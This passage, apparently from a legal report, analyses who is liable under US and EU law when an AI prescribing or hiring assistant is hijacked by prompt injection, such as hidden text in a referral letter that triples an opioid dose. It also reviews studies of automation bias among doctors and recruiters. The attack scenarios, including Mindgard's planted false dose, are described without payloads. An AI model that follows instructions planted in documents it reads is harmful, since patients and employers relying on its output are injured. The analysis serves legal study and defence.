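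A line at the bottom of the screen saying that AI can make mistakes probably wouldn't be an adequate warning, because it would lead doctors to expect random errors, not errors that someone may have planted deliberately. A better warning would explain that text in outside documents can change a recommended dose and that the doctor should compare the dose with the original letter. The vendor should also make sure the warning reaches doctors, since one in a technical manual for the hospital's IT department may never get to the person who signs prescriptions.

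A good warning helps the vendor but hurts the doctor, because the patient's malpractice lawyer could show the jury that the doctor did not check the letter despite an on-screen warning to do so. Vendors therefore have a reason to warn about everything, but doctors will soon stop reading a message that appears beside every recommendation.

This approach has limits for vendors. Under the third Restatement, a warning doesn't replace a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted. The maker may also have to warn patients directly when it has reason to know that doctors can't reduce the risk. A doctor can catch a tripled dose but can't see hidden text, so the result might depend on whether the court describes the risk as a wrong dose or as a secret instruction. The reason for the rule largely disappears in the later stages of Utah's renewal pilot, when no doctor sees the prescription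 before it goes out. The rule doesn't apply to Winters, since he used ChatGPT without a doctor.

The patient must also prove that a better warning would have made a difference. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), a case about a device for electroconvulsive therapy, California's Supreme Court held that a patient can do this by showing that the doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that a reasonable patient would then have declined the treatment. The patient doesn't have to show that the doctor would have refused to use the device. This is unlikely to help much in the PATIENT example, because few people in pain would refuse an opioid on learning that the hospital's software reads letters. The patient would do better to argue that a properly warned doctor would have checked the dose.

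### When federal approval blocks the lawsuit

Federal law sometimes prevents patients from suing the maker of a medical device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst during a heart procedure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter through premarket approval, its most demanding review process, which requires the maker to show that a device is safe and effective. The Supreme Court held that state courts could not impose safety requirements that differed from the FDA's or added to them. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the federal requirements and state law imposes the same duty.

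Most AI devices reach the market by an easier route, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let patients sue over a pacemaker cleared by that route, because the FDA had not set specific safety requirements for it. An assistant that suggests prescriptions may not count as a device if it falls under the FDA's exemption for decision support.

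The vendor in the PATIENT example therefore probably has no defence based on federal approval. If it did, that defence wouldn't protect the doctor or the hospital, since a malpractice claim concerns how they treated the patient. They could then have to pay damages for harm caused by an unsafe design that the patient couldn't sue the vendor over.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule prevents the vendor, the hospital and the doctor from treating the assistant as a separate wrongdoer.

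The rule allows other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. In the PATIENT example, the vendor could still blame the attacker, the hospital and the doctor. The rule would matter more if the model had hallucinated, because the vendor might then describe the model's behaviour as an independent event.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed different ways to divide liability. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from civil suits over errors when professionals such as doctors use their products with clients. In return, developers would have to publish certain information about how their models work and where they fail. This bill would probably be the worst of the proposals for the patient in the PATIENT example, who would be left to sue the doctor and the hospital. The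 AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. It would settle the dispute in *Garcia* about what counts as a product, though the patient would still have to prove the defect.

More proposals followed in autumn 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). They introduced it just after a hearing at which Hawley's position put him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). The bill would do little for a patient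 harmed by an assistant that misstates a dose, because misstating a dose isn't hacking.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act is more relevant. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The patient is a third party in the ordinary sense because they neither bought nor used the assistant. In October, Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* described the proposal as draft legislation.

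Senate negotiators have also discussed a broader law that would make companies responsible for designing safe AI products (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Prompt injection is a known risk, but lawmakers may not consider one patient's overdose major. The draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), which could include California's ban on blaming the AI. Ordinary negligence and product liability law might survive because they aren't specific to AI, but that would depend on the final wording.

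None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any unfinished bill would have to be reintroduced in the next one.

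## The European Union's new product liability rules

American courts have not settled whether an AI assistant is a product. New European Union rules that expressly include software will settle the question there when they take effect on 9 December 2026. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive, a manufacturer is liable for an injury that its defective product causes, even if it took every reasonable care. No court has applied the new Directive yet, so predictions about a hijacked assistant have to rest on its text and on rulings under the older law.

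In the PATIENT example, these rules would make a claim against the vendor much easier than in most American states, but they would give the rejected applicant in the APPLICANT example no claim.

### Software counts, information doesn't

Article 4 of the Directive lists software as a product. Recital 13, one of the numbered explanations that come before the articles and guide courts in reading them, says this applies whether a customer installs the software or uses it over the internet. It also says that a company that provides an AI system is its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. If a vendor builds such software into an assistant it sells, the vendor is liable for the software's defects, but the volunteers who wrote it are not.

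Recital 13 also excludes information, and a vendor might rely on this exclusion. In *VI v. KRONE-Verlag* (2021), a reader had a toxic skin reaction after following advice in a newspaper column to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The author had meant minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A vendor could argue that a wrong dose on a screen is also just bad advice. The patient would answer that the fault is in the software, which follows instructions in a letter, and that the wrong dose is only the result. This seems the better reading, because the same recital describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution".

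### Whom the patient could sue

The vendor is the obvious defendant. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells somebody else's AI agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer, so it is liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault.

The company that supplied the underlying language model could be liable as the maker of a defective component. It has a defence if the defect lies in the design of the finished product, and it would argue that it does, because the vendor chose to connect a general-purpose model to referral letters. If both companies are liable, the patient can collect the whole loss from either. If the vendor is outside the EU, the patient can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

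A hospital becomes a manufacturer if it develops a product for its own use, but not if it only uses the assistant. A hospital whose IT department rents a model and builds a prescribing assistant around it could therefore count as a manufacturer. Public funding wouldn't exempt it from liability. In *Veedfald* (2001), the Court of Justice refused to exempt a publicly funded Danish hospital service that had made its own fluid for flushing a donor kidney.

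A hospital could also count as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product it bought. The modification generally has to change what the product does in a way its maker didn't foresee, and create or increase a danger. Turning off a scanner with a switch the vendor provided probably isn't enough, since the vendor must have foreseen it. Connecting a letter-summarising tool to the prescribing system might be enough.

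### Proving the claim

Under Article 10, the patient has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them.

Article 6 covers personal injury and resulting financial losses, such as medical bills and lost wages. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test concerns the expectations of the general public, so it doesn't matter that this doctor knew the assistant was unreliable. A court must consider cybersecurity requirements, among other factors, and according to recital 32 a security vulnerability can make a product defective. The Directive doesn't require the patient to propose a reasonable safer design, as most American courts would, but a design that would have stopped the attack is still good evidence of a defect.

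Two other parts of the test help the patient. Foreseeable use includes predictable lapses, and recital 31 gives the example of someone who loses concentration while using a machine. A doctor who signs a prescription too quickly in a busy clinic makes a similar mistake. Under the same recital, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a vendor can't avoid liability by telling doctors to check every dose against the original letter.

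The vendor can reply that a court must also consider a product's intended users, and that it sold this one to trained professionals who know what a normal opioid dose is. It can add that an assistant isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a vendor using GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't lose just because GPT-6 Astra resists more attacks. But if the vendor keeps control of the assistant after selling it, for example by updating it, the court also considers when that control ended. An assistant that was acceptably safe in 2027 could therefore become defective by 2029 if the vendor is still running it and has done nothing about newer attacks.

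To test the causal link, an expert could run the assistant on the letter with and without the hidden text, but the patient would first need to obtain the letter.

### Getting the evidence

European courts have traditionally given claimants much less access to an opponent's documents than American courts do, but Article 9 narrows the gap. Once the patient has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court must order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The patient could ask for the results of the vendor's prompt injection tests, its records of earlier attacks and its logs of the session. The vendor may also have to compile new documents from data it holds, and the court can require it to present technical material in an understandable form.

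Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that many member states don't protect communications with a company's in-house lawyers. In those states, a vendor that ran its injection tests through in-house lawyers might have to hand them over. In the Workday case, by contrast, an American judge let the company withhold its bias tests because its lawyers had directed them.

If the vendor refuses to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the assistant was defective. This presumption gives vendors a strong incentive to disclose. It is especially important in Finland, where the bill rules out fines for refusing, according to Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*.

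Article 9 requires only the parties to a lawsuit to disclose evidence, and the Directive leaves evidence held by third parties to national law. This is a weakness because the hospital probably has the original letter. A patient who sues only the vendor could get access to years of test data and still lack the one file that contains the hidden text.

Losing the letter might not defeat the patient's claim. Without it, nobody can tell whether an attacker planted the dose or the assistant hallucinated it. But the patient doesn't have to prove there was an attacker, because an assistant that triples an opioid dose for no reason may be defective too.

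### When the court presumes a defect

Article 10 lets a claimant rely on several presumptions instead of proving the whole case, including one that applies when the vendor refuses to disclose evidence. The vendor can try to rebut any of them.

A court must presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury. The EU's AI Act will impose such requirements on high-risk systems, but legislators have postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Until then, the patient would have to rely on other rules. If the assistant counts as a medical device, the EU's device regulation already requires its maker to take information security into account.

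The court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use. The Directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes. The patient would argue that tripling a dose is just as obvious a malfunction. The presumption is for cases where nobody could seriously dispute that something was wrong with the product. That may become clear only after the injury, so a malfunction can qualify even if the doctor missed it, though the vendor might argue otherwise. The false kidney summary from the earlier variation is a harder case, because a wrong summary could have many causes.

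The presumption for technically complex cases could therefore be more useful. If the patient would still face excessive difficulty proving a defect or its causal link to the injury after seeing the vendor's evidence, the patient only has to show that it is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulty and says the patient doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The Finnish and Swedish bills use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and Reed Smith suggests that courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows this.

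A hijack can take a long time to discover, and the Directive makes some allowance for that. The patient has three years to sue, starting only when they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the responsible company. But the claim normally expires ten years after the assistant went on the market.

### What the vendor can answer

The table lists some arguments the vendor might make and how they would probably fare, assuming the patient has shown a defect.

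| The vendor's argument | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A criminal planted the text | Doesn't reduce the vendor's liability to the patient |
| The contract with the hospital caps what the vendor pays | Doesn't bind the patient |
| The weakness appeared only after the assistant was on sale | Fails if it came from software or updates under the vendor's control |
| The hospital never installed the security update | May succeed if the weakness was new and the hospital controlled the installation |
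| Nobody could have discovered the weakness | Fails, because prompt injection is well known |

The first row comes from Article 13, under which a third party's act or omission doesn't reduce the liability of a defective product's maker if the defect also contributed to the injury. Recital 55 gives the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The attacker's crime therefore doesn't reduce the vendor's liability, even if it was serious and hard to foresee. This largely settles a question that takes up much of the American law on superseding causes.

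The fourth row is less certain. Recital 51 excuses a manufacturer when a product's owner fails to install a security update. But if the weakness was there from the start, the hospital's failure to install the update looks like an omission by a third party, which doesn't reduce the vendor's liability. Many vendors can't rely on the recital because they run their assistants in the cloud and install the updates themselves.

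### "No one can fully prevent prompt injection"

A vendor could cite David C here too, and argue that it can't be liable for something nobody knows how to prevent.

Article 11 does not include a defence that a problem has no complete solution. The closest is the development risk defence, which excuses a manufacturer if the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Experts have already written about prompt injection at length, and an article explaining why it has no complete solution would be evidence against a vendor that raised this defence.

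Germany's Federal Court of Justice drew this distinction in 1995, in a case about a reusable mineral water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack. The manufacturer argued that no inspection could have found the crack. The court held that the defence didn't apply, because the industry already knew that reused bottles could have such cracks.

The vendor might describe the defect more narrowly and argue that nobody had seen this particular attack before. A court could accept that argument if the technique was new, but it is more likely to see the defect as the assistant's general tendency to follow instructions in the documents it reads. In Finland the vendor couldn't use the defence at all, because Finnish law has long excluded it and the new bill does the same.

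But the argument has more force at an earlier stage, when the court decides whether the assistant was defective. People can reasonably expect a bottle to be free of cracks because nearly all bottles are, but it's less clear that they can expect an assistant to resist every attack when no assistant does. A 2009 ruling by the same German court shows how judges might handle this. A driver had sued a carmaker, alleging that side airbags had gone off without a crash and caused a stroke. The court said that a manufacturer must use the safety measures that are technically possible and reasonable. If a danger remains, courts should weigh its severity and likelihood against the product's benefits, and ask whether the manufacturer should have sold the product at all.

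On that approach, the vendor's case depends on what it sold the assistant to do. Suppose the assistant follows the instructions in one malicious letter in 480, about the rate OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra in internal tests. That rate might be good enough for software that sorts letters by department, but it is much harder to defend for software that recommends opioids, especially if the vendor left out a simple dose limit that would have caught the error. A dose limit would not have helped with the false kidney summary, so the vendor would have a better chance of showing that it did what was possible. It would still have to explain why the summary drew on an outside letter when the laboratory's results were available.

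### What becomes of the doctor's carelessness

The doctor is also a third party under Article 13, so the doctor's failure to notice the tripled dose doesn't reduce the vendor's liability to the patient. In the earlier example of a $2 million loss, the jury assigned 20% of the fault to the vendor, which paid $400,000 under several-only liability. Under the Directive, the vendor would owe the patient the full $2 million.

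The vendor could still argue that the defect didn't cause the injury. This might work if the doctor had known the dose was dangerous and prescribed it anyway. The argument would be weak if the doctor had trusted the recommendation, because the assistant's purpose is to produce recommendations for doctors to rely on.

The patient's own fault, however, can reduce or eliminate the compensation. A patient who typed a false bulletin into a chatbot to get opioids, as Mindgard's testers did, would probably recover little or nothing.

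The Directive leaves claims against the doctor and hospital to national law. The patient can sue them for negligence at the same time as suing the vendor, but can't collect twice for the same loss. Some countries also allow claims without negligence. In *Dutrueux* (2011), a faulty heated mattress burned a 13-year-old during an operation at a French public hospital. The Court of Justice held that a hospital that only uses a product falls outside the 1985 directive, so France could make it liable without fault under its own law. The new Directive also preserves claims on grounds other than a product's defect. A patient injured in a French public hospital might therefore have a claim that doesn't depend on negligence, though a court would have to decide whether the French rule covers an AI assistant as it covered the mattress.

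### How the vendor could recover some of the money

After paying the patient, the vendor can seek a contribution from other companies that are liable under the Directive, such as the maker of the language model. National law determines whether the vendor can also recover money from the hospital, the doctor or the attacker.

Suppose the fault divides as in the earlier example, with 60% for the attacker, 20% for the vendor and 10% each for the hospital and the doctor, and the vendor has paid €2 million. If national law makes the hospital and doctor contribute only their own shares, the vendor gets back €400,000. If they must also help cover the missing attacker's share in proportion to their fault, it gets back €1 million. In both cases the vendor has to pursue the money and bears the loss if the hospital or doctor can't pay, but the patient doesn't have to wait for the result.

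Article 12 has a special rule for small software companies. Suppose a firm with a handful of employees wrote the component that extracts text from incoming letters, and the component passed on invisible words. If the vendor agreed in its contract not to seek money from the firm, that agreement is binding. The patient can still sue the firm. Freeman and colleagues report that Germany and Slovakia left the Article 12 rule out of their bills, and that the German government considered it unnecessary because contract law already allows such agreements.

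### Why the rejected applicant has no claim

The Directive covers personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. The 55-year-old in the APPLICANT example missed out on a salary, which lawyers call pure economic loss because it doesn't result from any of these harms. Recital 24 states that neither pure economic loss nor discrimination should trigger liability by itself. The applicant would therefore have no claim under the Directive, even if it were undisputed that a defect in the assistant had cost them the job. The same limit applies to other kinds of software. ActuIA contrasts the harm to people that the Directive covers with the losses that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear when they use its AI agent.

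An applicant who became seriously depressed after the rejection might try to claim under the Directive, which covers medically recognised harm to psychological health. Depression can meet that requirement, but it would be harder to convince a court that people expect a résumé ranking to protect their health.

The applicant would have to rely on discrimination law instead. EU rules on age discrimination in employment expressly cover recruitment, which avoids the American dispute over whether outside applicants can sue. But the applicant would still have to connect the rejection to age.

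### The AI Liability Directive that never passed

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to help people who sue over AI under national negligence rules. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Under the proposal, claimants would still have had to prove carelessness, but it would have been easier to get evidence and prove causation. A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it. The court would also normally have presumed that a defendant's breach of a duty of care caused the AI's output if the claimant showed that the breach had occurred, that it had probably influenced the output, and that the output had led to the harm. These rules would have applied to hospitals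 and employers as well as vendors, and to any harm that national law compensates. The Commission gave discrimination in recruitment as an example.

The withdrawn proposal would probably have helped neither the patient nor the applicant. Its recital 15 excluded cases in which an AI system only gave information or advice to a person who took it into account and then acted. The Commission reasoned that such harm can be traced to a human decision, so proving causation is no harder than usual. The doctor who signs the prescription and the hiring manager who follows the ranking both act on an AI system's advice in this way. The proposal would have mattered more where no person makes the decision, as when software rejects applicants or renews a prescription automatically.

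The Commission's reasoning is questionable when an assistant has been hijacked. It may be easy to prove that the doctor's signature led to the overdose, but the patient still has to find out why the assistant gave the wrong dose and whether the hospital could have prevented it. The hospital's logs and settings would show this, but the Directive that passed requires a hospital to disclose them only if it is also the manufacturer.

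Some members of the European Parliament want the proposal back. In a debate in October 2026, the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak asked for a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But the AI Act mostly sets obligations for companies and lets regulators punish them, and doesn't itself give an injured patient a right to compensation. Another Socialist, Brando Benifei, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. A new proposal that kept the old recital 15 would leave one of those gaps open, since it would still exclude professionals who follow an AI's advice.

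### Which countries are ready

A directive has to become national law before people can rely on it against a private company. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass laws implementing this one, and at least four of the 27 have done so. Hungary was first, in December 2025, followed by Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July, according to Reed Smith. Germany's parliament approved its law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October (Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*). Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that German courts will have to decide when a software error justifies compensation.

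In late summer, another eleven countries had draft laws, including Italy, the Netherlands and Poland. Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Some of these countries may have made progress since, but others will clearly be late. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament in October, but Januschewsky found on 4 December that the government had still not introduced a bill. Northern Ireland also has to adopt the rules, although it left the EU with the rest of the United Kingdom (CMS's *Transposition Time*).

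If the PATIENT example happened in a country that had missed the deadline, the patient would have to sue the vendor under the old national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as the law's wording allows. If this isn't enough, the patient may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

### Assistants that are already on the market

The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on 9 December under neither the old directive nor the new one. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

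The 1985 directive still governs older products, including most of the assistants that hospitals use today. It already contained the rule that a third party's act doesn't reduce the maker's liability. But it doesn't mention software, and lawyers disagreed for decades about whether it covered any. It also lacks the new rules on disclosure and the presumptions of defect, and it lets a manufacturer escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, with no exception for updates.

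An assistant can move from the old rules to the new ones if its maker changes it enough. Recital 40 treats a product that is substantially modified by a software update as new from the date of the change. If a vendor launched a tool for summarising letters in 2025 and added dose recommendations in 2027, the patient would have a good argument that the new rules apply. The argument is weaker if the vendor only replaced the language model with one that resists more attacks. A substantial modification normally has to create or increase a danger, so the older law, which is less generous to the patient, could still apply after that update.

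It's also unclear which directive applies when a hospital signs up in 2027 for a cloud service that has been on sale since 2025. The vendor would argue that the product reached the market in 2025. An injured patient could reply that the hospital's subscription is a new supply, much as a car built in 2027 is a new product even if the model is older. A hospital choosing an assistant now can't be sure of the answer until a court decides.

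## Human oversight in law and in experiments

European and American rules both rely on a person to catch an AI system's bad advice. The EU's AI Act requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and American law exempts some medical software from device regulation if a doctor can check the basis for its advice. In experiments, doctors stopped most of the dangerously wrong doses they saw but followed many other errors, and people choosing job applicants largely copied a biased AI's choices.

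### What the AI Act asks of vendors and deployers

Most duties in the AI Act apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, so the ranking assistant in the APPLICANT example would qualify. The assistant in the PATIENT example probably would too, because EU law generally treats software that informs treatment decisions as a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale.

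The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as amended in July 2026, requires vendors to design systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice anomalies, interpret their output and override or stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence contradicts it. A vendor could probably meet this requirement with a training session and an on-screen reminder, but a doctor who knows about automation bias can still trust a wrong dose.

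The Act generally requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Utah is stricter with Nolla's acne prescriptions, which two doctors must approve in the pilot's first stage.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its output by exploiting its vulnerabilities. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but hidden text in a referral letter fits the description. An employer who asks for a résumé isn't asking the applicant to change the ranking, so a vendor's argument that the request made the applicant authorised would seem weak.

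The security measures only have to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. The Joint Research Centre (2023), the Commission's research service, concluded that vendors can often make up for a model's weaknesses with protections elsewhere in the system, but that some high-risk systems built on emerging technology may be unable to comply. An assistant that reads outside letters and recommends opioids could be one of them if David C is right that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. The vendor couldn't comply by relying on a doctor's review alone, because oversight under Article 14 is required in addition to the other safeguards.

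Article 26 requires the deployer, here a hospital or employer, to follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears dangerous and keep the automatic logs. The article doesn't mention time, but a hospital that tells doctors to check every recommendation without giving them time to do it is arguably not supporting them.

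The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. Systems on sale by then will generally be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design.

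The amendments also weakened a duty on AI literacy. Vendors and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures that support such understanding.

### The American exemption for software that a doctor can check

The FDA regulates some medical software as a device. In 2016 Congress exempted software that meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart traces.
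2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions, for example by recommending a treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the maker doesn't intend them to "rely primarily" on the software.

The assistant in the PATIENT example could meet all four. Doctronic's public chatbot probably doesn't when it advises patients directly, because patients aren't health professionals.

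The FDA explains the conditions in guidance it revised in January 2026. For the fourth, it recommends that vendors describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations and what data it uses. The software should also point out missing or unexpected patient data. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, since the professional probably wouldn't have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The revision is more lenient towards software that gives only one recommendation. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

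The exemption lets a vendor use the doctor's review as a reason for less regulation. An exempt vendor doesn't have to show the FDA that its assistant is safe and effective, or submit the plan for handling security vulnerabilities that the FDA requires for internet-connected devices. The fourth condition depends on what the vendor intends and makes possible, so a link to the original referral letter might help satisfy it even if no doctor opens the letter.

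If the patient sued, the vendor could point to the same link and argue that it had designed the assistant for doctors who check its output. The patient could answer that an exemption from regulation isn't a finding that the product is safe. The vendor's argument would be weaker if its advertisements had promised that doctors would no longer need to read the letters.

A hijack can also defeat the purpose of the fourth condition, because the attacker can change both the recommendation and the basis for it. For example, a doctor who reviewed the false kidney summary would find that it supports an ordinary dose of morphine.

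### How often doctors catch wrong advice

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), a study of 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated hospital ward in London. Each doctor assessed six patients, played by a mannequin, with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI's recommendation and could change their decisions. The researchers had written the AI's recommendations themselves, and those for two of the six patients were dangerously wrong.

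The researchers then asked whether the doctors would stop the AI's treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically. The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The figure rises to 92% if requests for a second opinion also count as stops, on the assumption that a senior colleague would have rejected the advice. A researcher playing a nurse tried to change each doctor's mind in one of the unsafe cases, and persuaded only two of the 38 to accept the unsafe advice.

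The conditions favoured the doctors. They chose their own dose before seeing the AI's, had no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on patients in real time. The unsafe doses were also extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this could overstate how often doctors would stop bad advice.

The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If one recommendation in 1,000 were dangerous and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 350 safe recommendations for every dangerous one they caught, and a hospital would soon be tempted to ask them to object less often.

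Eye-tracking glasses worked for half of the doctors, who looked at the AI's screen 37% more after unsafe advice than after safe advice, but not significantly more at its explanations, the patient's chart or the monitor. They seem to have recognised the unsafe doses from what they already knew. Such knowledge would help them catch a tripled opioid dose but not the false kidney summary.

A trial with a language model was less encouraging. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the doctors received suggestions without errors,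 while the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Doctors who received error-free suggestions scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received suggestions with errors in half of the cases scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the cases without errors, the loss in the other cases may have been about 28 points. But every doctor in the trial had access to AI, so part of the gap could be the benefit of good advice rather than the harm from bad advice. The trial still shows that 20 hours of training doesn't fully protect doctors, so the AI Act's literacy duty would probably not have been enough even before the EU weakened it.

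*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments, with 105 and 118 doctors, that tested whether doctors learn from their patients' recoveries that an AI is wrong. Each doctor saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

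In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The drug's true effectiveness was therefore 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect.

| | "High sensitivity" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | True value for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% | – |
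| Experiment 1: doctors' rating of its effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% | – |
| Experiment 2: doctors' rating of its effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average doctor withheld the drug from about 13 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients but only 3 of the others. At those recovery rates, the false label led to about five fewer recoveries per doctor. In the second, the average doctor gave a useless drug to about 23 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and saw most of them recover. That left only about seven untreated patients for comparison, so following the label also made it harder for doctors to see that it was wrong.

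The disease was invented, so the doctors couldn't use their training. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that trusting the only guidance available may therefore have been partly sensible. Doctors know far more about opioids. The result is more relevant to a hijack that lasts for weeks, for example through a false dose in a patient's stored history like the one Mindgard planted. A hospital can't assume that its doctors will notice such a problem from their patients' outcomes.

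Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build the radiologists' trust. An attacker who hijacked an assistant that had worked well for months would benefit from the same kind of trust.

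*Black Box Warning* cites an older study of heart traces in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. That is better than the mammography result, but about 10% of cases still led to unnecessary drugs.

Other experiments show that doctors benefit from listening to AI. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 American doctors a video of a patient with chest pain and let them revise their answers with help from GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among doctors who saw a white man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman. Only 12% had initially chosen the correct answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department.

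The study shows what a hospital would lose by telling its doctors to ignore the assistant. It doesn't show that doctors can tell good advice from bad, because it covered a single case and the advice was mostly good. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased suggestions markedly reduced the gains, so the doctors who gain most may also be the most exposed to bad advice.

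### How closely people follow a biased hiring tool

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 528 Americans, recruited online, in a résumé-screening task covering 16 jobs. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified men, two of them white and two Black, Hispanic or Asian. The fifth candidate lacked the qualifications. The researchers wrote the AI's recommendations and varied how strongly the recommendations favoured one race.

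Because participants had to choose three people, those who avoided the unqualified candidate always chose more from one group than from the other. For well-paid jobs, they chose mostly white candidates 49% of the time without AI, 75% when the AI moderately favoured white candidates (at a rate based on tests of real models), and 90% when it recommended only white candidates. The figure was 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates.

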